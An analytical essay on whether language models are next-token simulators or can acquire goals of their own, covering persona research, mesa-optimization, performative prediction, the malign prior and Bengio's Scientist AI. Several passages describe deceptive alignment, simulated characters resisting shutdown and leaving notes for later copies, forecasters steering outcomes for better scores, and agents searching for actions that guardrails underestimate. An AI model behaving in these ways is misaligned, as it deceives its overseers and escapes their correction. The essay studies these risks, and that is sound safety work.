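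A test with Claude Opus 4 shows how easily one can misread a model's statements. Researchers wrote the start of a private thought for the model, about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are the standard example of a misaligned AI's goal, and the model's post-training is unlikely to have rewarded making them, so Marks and colleagues reasonably conclude that the network drew on stories about AI. But the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the test is evidence about which goals the network associates with AI characters, not evidence that the Assistant had been hiding one.

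### Whether rewards replace the simulator

The case against the simulator view is that companies no longer train models only to predict existing text. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) distinguishes pretraining, which makes a token more probable because it came next in an existing text, from reinforcement learning, which makes a token more probable because the model generated it in an attempt that earned a high reward. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities are no longer forecasts of what anybody would write. Similarly, a chess network trained on grandmasters' games learns to predict their moves, while one trained to win may come to prefer moves that no grandmaster would have considered.

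This is an important difference, but there is also a mathematical connection between the two. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained probabilities. If p is the probability that the pretrained network gives a response, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal outcome of training gives the response a new probability proportional to

p × e^(r/β).

Suppose that one response in 1,000 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. Training with β = 0.2 raises the share of rewarded responses from 0.1 per cent to 13 per cent, and training with β = 0.1 raises it to 96 per cent. The formula has the same form as updating on evidence, so Hubinger and colleagues count this kind of training as another way to condition a predictor. On this reading, training makes the simulator imitate the sort of author whose responses would score well.

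This reading explains less as the penalty gets weaker. When rewards can multiply a response's probability by many thousands, the model's behaviour depends more on what earns reward than on what any writer would do. Many rounds of training can also build up strategies so rare at the start that no character in the pretraining text would have used them. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether a predictor is the best way to think about models after reinforcement learning from human ratings.

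Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a post-trained model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. They describe two opposing views. In the first, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims of its own. In the second, it is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask for its own reasons.

The personas research supports the operating-system view to the extent that a network's characters explain how it generalises from new training. But most of this evidence comes from short additional training on narrow data, or from fairly small models, so it is weaker evidence about agents that companies have trained at length to succeed at difficult tasks. A mask that fitted perfectly would also pass most of these tests, as would the hospital impostor until somebody changed his role.

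### A character with tools

Even if the simulator view is completely right and the network has no goals of its own, the goals of a character it simulates can still lead to real harm. A swindler's letter in a novel normally stays in the novel, but if the novelist's secretary mailed every letter in the manuscript, a real person could lose money. Programs that connect language models to email, bank accounts and computer systems play the secretary's role, because they turn text shaped by the character's goals into actions.

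*How LLMs are and are not myopic* similarly argues that pretraining does not reward a network for seeking power to improve its predictions, but that a network that learns to predict power-seeking agents can still produce power-seeking behaviour. For example, an accurate simulation of someone who would resist being switched off includes that resistance.

Harmful characters may cause a lot of trouble even if they are rare. If one task in 100,000 leads a model into such a character, and agents carry out ten million tasks a day, 100 harmful characters would appear each day. Most would probably be incompetent or disappear when the task ended. But a character can also leave notes for later sessions or write instructions for other copies of the model. Those notes are strong evidence of what kind of character wrote them, so the natural prediction for a later run that reads them is to continue in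 the same character. A goal could therefore outlast the conversation in which it arose, even though the network retains nothing from one conversation to the next.

Whether the goal belonged to the character or to the network makes no difference to the victim, but it affects how a developer can remove the goal. The experiments on inoculation prompting and alignment pretraining suggest that a developer can remove a character's goal by changing the prompt, the training examples or the pretraining text about AI. If the network had a goal of its own, changing the character might change only how the network pursued it.

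## Whether training for accuracy can give a predictor a goal of its own

Pretraining rewards a network only for accuracy, so it isn't obvious how the network could acquire a goal behind all its characters. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen. Training might build a search procedure with an objective into the network. A predictor's forecasts might influence the outcomes that determine its score. The simplest explanation of some data might involve agents who want to mislead whoever relies on the predictions.

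### What training rewards and what the system does

Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that training a network to predict the next token doesn't necessarily make it want to predict the next token, because the process that shapes a system is different from what goes on inside it. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but somebody working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can swear an oath of celibacy with a brain that evolution shaped for having children. Similarly, next-token prediction shaped the language model, but what goes on inside the model may look nothing like it. For example, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, and found that it represents the number of characters so far as a position on a helix in six dimensions, then rotates such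 curves to compare quantities.

Alexander is replying to people who say that a mere next-token predictor can't really think, but his distinction also matters for safety. Knowing that developers trained a network only to predict doesn't let us conclude that it has no goals, or that it aims at accuracy. It could be like a plant, which evolution shaped but which doesn't try to do anything.

### Search inside a trained network

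*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is an optimizer. The worry has two premises: that training sometimes favours networks that search, and that the objective of the search may differ from the one used in training.

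For the first premise, Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model. Training can apply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of candidate solutions. There are N kinds of situation, and each needs a different solution. It costs training f(x) bits to build a search that contributes x bits in whatever situation the network meets. The remaining bits go into ready-made rules and have to be shared among the situations, so each situation gets

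(P − f(x)) / N + x bits.

Suppose P is 400 and f(x) is x². With 4 situations, rules alone provide 100 bits per situation, and adding the best amount of search raises this only to 101. With 40 situations, rules alone provide 10 bits per situation, while putting everything into search provides 20. Search therefore helps more when situations are more varied. Its advantage is probably smaller than in this model, which assumes that no rule helps in more than one situation, because good heuristics often do.

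Search can also be a compact solution. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for finding paths, so training that favours short descriptions might produce the general method even if it uses only one maze. A network that has to predict people may also need to reason about how they pursue their aims, and could then reuse the same machinery to pursue an aim itself.

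The argument for the second premise is that developers train a network by scoring its outputs, without checking its objective. Suppose they reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks red things does just as well in training as one that seeks doors, but in a building with blue doors and red chairs it would go to the chairs. A substitute objective may also be easier to use. Children avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts, which takes far less thought than working out how an injured toe might affect their chances of passing on their genes.

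This seems to apply only partly to pretraining. The text is extremely varied and people with plans wrote much of it, so pretraining puts some pressure on a model to learn search. But the planning that researchers have found in language models is a search for what a poet would write next, and its target changes with the poet. Training on text by swindlers, physicists and poets doesn't obviously reward any aim that stays the same across all of them, except accuracy. A substitute objective also has less room to develop, because the right answer follows immediately after every prediction. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues argue that prediction is the easiest objective they know of to instil correctly, because it is simple.

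The best reply is that a network with an unrelated goal might predict well in order to achieve that goal. If it understood that poor predictions would lead training to change it, it could predict accurately until it had a chance to do something else. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and log loss can't rule it out, because the network's predictions might be identical to an honest predictor's. However, such a network would have to use some of its capacity to represent the goal and work out that accuracy serves it, while an ordinary predictor gives the same answer without either step. That seems a good reason to think pretraining is unlikely to produce such a network, though it isn't proof.

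Rewarding an agent for completing long tasks makes both premises more plausible. An agent repairing a large program meets obstacles that weren't in its training, and choosing actions by their likely consequences helps it get past them. If the reward comes only after hundreds of steps, the agent could earn it equally well by pursuing many substitute objectives, such as making the tests pass.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

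Another problem is that a prediction can influence its own target. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), the makers of a forecasting machine start to worry that it will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

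Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the probability of a bank run. If the forecast is below 0.5, a run happens with probability 0.4. If it is above 0.5, enough customers panic that the probability rises to 0.99. Two forecasts, 0.4 and 0.99, are then self-consistent, meaning that each is correct once published.

| Published forecast | Probability of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
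| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.97 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

Both forecasts are honest, but the second has a much lower loss because it makes the outcome nearly certain. If developers reward the system for the accuracy of its published forecasts, they reward it for causing the run.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a forecast influences the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is sometimes dishonest. Suppose the probability of a strike is 0.3 plus half the published forecast. Only a forecast of 0.6 matches the probability it produces, and its expected log loss is 0.97 bits. A forecast of 0.8 makes the probability 0.7, so it is wrong, but its expected loss is only 0.92 bits.

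*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a more disturbing example. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For some patients, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. No forecast for these patients can match the risk that results from it, since any forecast above 70 per cent lowers the risk to 20 by triggering the care, and any other forecast leaves it at 90. The forecast with the best expected score is 70 per cent, the closest the system can get to 90 without triggering the care that would save most of them.

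### Training with and without the loop

Pretraining on a fixed text doesn't create this incentive, because a prediction can't change the token that comes next. A network that learned from old records of bank runs would also lack the incentive, even if forecasts had caused some of those runs.

Retraining on new data is a less clear case. Suppose the newspaper's system starts with a forecast of 0.3. Runs then happen 40 per cent of the time, and retraining on those outcomes moves the forecast to 0.4, where it stays. If it starts at 0.6, runs happen 99 per cent of the time and the forecast moves to 0.99. Each round of retraining treats the outcomes as given, so it never compares the losses of 0.4 and 0.99, and the starting forecast determines which one the system reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such training safer because it leads to honest forecasts without rewarding the system for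 choosing among them.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this kind of result to a broad class of methods that learn continually from new data. It mentions recommendation systems and traffic forecasts as cases where new models learn from data that earlier ones influenced. But a self-consistent forecast needn't be a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining settles on the model with the highest loss. A developer who noticed this would have a commercial reason to look for forecasts that score better, and that would restore the incentive to steer.

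Hudson lists several ways this could happen even if no one deliberately trains a system on its influence. Developers might run several versions and keep the one with the best record. Customers might likewise switch to whichever forecaster has been most accurate. Or a network trained only on history might contain a search for the forecast with the best expected score. That search would be harmless on old records, but it would choose 0.99 once the newspaper started publishing its output. In this last case, mesa-optimization and performative prediction combine, so a goal of scoring well can be dangerous even if it matches the training objective perfectly.

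A system could also learn to favour 0.99 from just a table of past forecasts and their scores, without wanting a bank run in any rich sense. An experimenter could test this by having customers ignore the newspaper and checking whether the system looks for another way to cause a run.

Hudson's remedy is to score each of two predictors on how much better it does than the other. Making a run certain would make the outcome easier for both to predict, so neither would gain. He proves that this can remove the incentive to manipulate a decision-maker who asks what each possible action would lead to, and it also worked in small experiments. The main proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities, which real predictors won't know.

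### The malign prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano described a stranger possibility. It concerns Solomonoff induction, the ideal method that weights every program by its length and its past accuracy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
2. Some of these beings want influence beyond their own universe, and realise that somebody elsewhere may be using Solomonoff's method to make important decisions.
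3. They work out what data that person is likely to see, and arrange for the part of their universe that the program reads as its output to contain accurate predictions.
4. Their program gains weight through its accuracy. At a crucial moment, they make a false prediction that serves their ends.

This works only if the beings' program carries at least as much weight as the honest one. It could, because the honest program has to describe our universe and then specify which camera or file in it the data come from. The beings can work out for themselves which data matter, so their program doesn't have to specify this. If that made it 20 bits shorter than the honest program, it would start with about a million times the weight.

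Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't rule out a predictor with a goal of its own. It allows extra loss up to the length of the true program in bits, and a single well-timed lie might add only 10 bits.

There are several good objections. The beings would have to divide their influence among many possible targets, which would use up some or all of the bits they saved. Their program must also specify where in their universe to read its output. And they can't run Solomonoff's method to see what its user will predict, because no computer can run it.

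The main objection to applying the argument to real systems is that a network with a fixed amount of computation per token can't simulate a universe until life evolves in it. Christiano himself treated it as possible rather than likely that the argument applies to the advanced AI systems people will build. A predictor with limited computation might still reason about such beings without simulating them, much as it might suspect that a hostile AI wrote a research paper, but it would need some reason to think they explain its data better than the ordinary world does. The more general point still applies to real systems: a long record of accuracy isn't enough to tell whether a source is honest or waiting for the right moment to lie. Deceptive alignment has the same structure, with the network in place of the beings.

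### Building a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who leads the nonprofit LawZero, wants to use the difference between predicting and steering. He and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act). They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

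*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in more detail, starting with the data. An ordinary language model learns to continue a flat-earther's essay as a flat-earther would. The Scientist AI instead receives the statement that a certain website made a certain claim in 2025, and treats the truth of the claim as a separate, hidden variable. Users can then ask how likely the claim is to be true, rather than what somebody would write about it. This is meant to stop the predictor from taking on the goals of the people whose writing it learns from.

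The training must also be consequence-invariant, which means developers never reward or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its predictions. They can't choose between two versions by checking which made better forecasts after release. They can add what happened after release to the data for a later training run, but only as more facts for the predictor to explain.

Finally, ordinary software around the predictor, called the scaffold, decides what to release. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. For the bank, the predictor would report a 0.4 chance of a run if the newspaper published 0.4, and a 0.99 chance if it published 0.99. The predictor therefore accounts for its own influence but leaves the choice between the two forecasts to the scaffold, which follows criteria written by people.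 *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this design moves the problem of several self-consistent forecasts to the scaffold rather than removing it. That is still an improvement, because people can read the scaffold's rules much more easily than a network's weights.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

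probability ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, before training favours some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The answer depends on those two numbers, which nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. If a predictor had to underestimate the danger in 20 separate questions, and did so independently 1 per cent of the time, it would get all 20 wrong with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. But a single hidden goal could cause all 20 errors. If one network in 10,000 had such a goal, the probability of getting all 20 wrong would be about 10⁻⁴. Bengio and colleagues reply that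 training has no signal that would favour such a network, so C should be small. This is plausible for goals that don't help prediction, but less convincing if the machinery for modelling planners is useful and easily turns into a planner with its own objective, as the argument about mesa-optimization suggests it might.

The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The paper specifies what the conversion of raw text must achieve but doesn't provide a method. The design rules out starting from an existing pretrained language model, so a developer would have to give up the most capable predictors now available. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the approach would fall short for both practical and theoretical reasons, and that if it succeeded, it would have the same alignment failures as agents.

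Bengio accepts that companies and their customers want agents. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he suggested that in the short term a predictor without goals could improve the guardrails around agents that nobody fully trusts. This seems the most promising use, since a guardrail only has to estimate whether a proposed action is harmful. However, the agent might be searching for actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates, much as the search in the SmartVault finds footage that looks good.

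### Reward as the source of goals

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the danger comes from reinforcement learning rather than prediction. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that today's language models get their competence largely from imitating people, which he calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A person can predict what a rude colleague will say without saying it, but a language model generates text by outputting its predictions. If the people in its training data mostly behave decently, the model will too.

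Byrnes expects AI that works more like the brain, whose competent behaviour he attributes entirely to reinforcement learning, to replace language models eventually. Such a system might still learn about the world by predicting its sensations, as Alexander says people do, but rewards would determine what it did with that knowledge. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he says his extra concern is not about today's language models or somewhat better ones. The title of his July 2026 post calls reinforcement learning combined with search "a terrifying way to build AGI", meaning AI with general abilities like a person's.

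His view fits the bank example well, since pretraining on fixed text gives a system no reason to cause a run, while rewarding it for results does give it one. But much of his pessimism rests on a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. He imagines an optimist objecting that he has no evidence about them, and replies that there is no evidence either way. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the good behaviour of current models as proof that later ones will be safe, but it gives us little reason to share his confidence that later ones will be ruthless.

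We can test part of his claim without brain-like AI, because companies already use reinforcement learning on language models. Researchers could train two copies of one pretrained network to forecast bank runs in a simulated town. One copy would learn from recorded outcomes, and the other would earn rewards for the accuracy of forecasts that the townspeople had read. If the reward makes the difference, only the second copy should learn to prefer 0.99 whatever forecast it started with, provided it tried enough different forecasts to discover that causing a panic earns a high reward.
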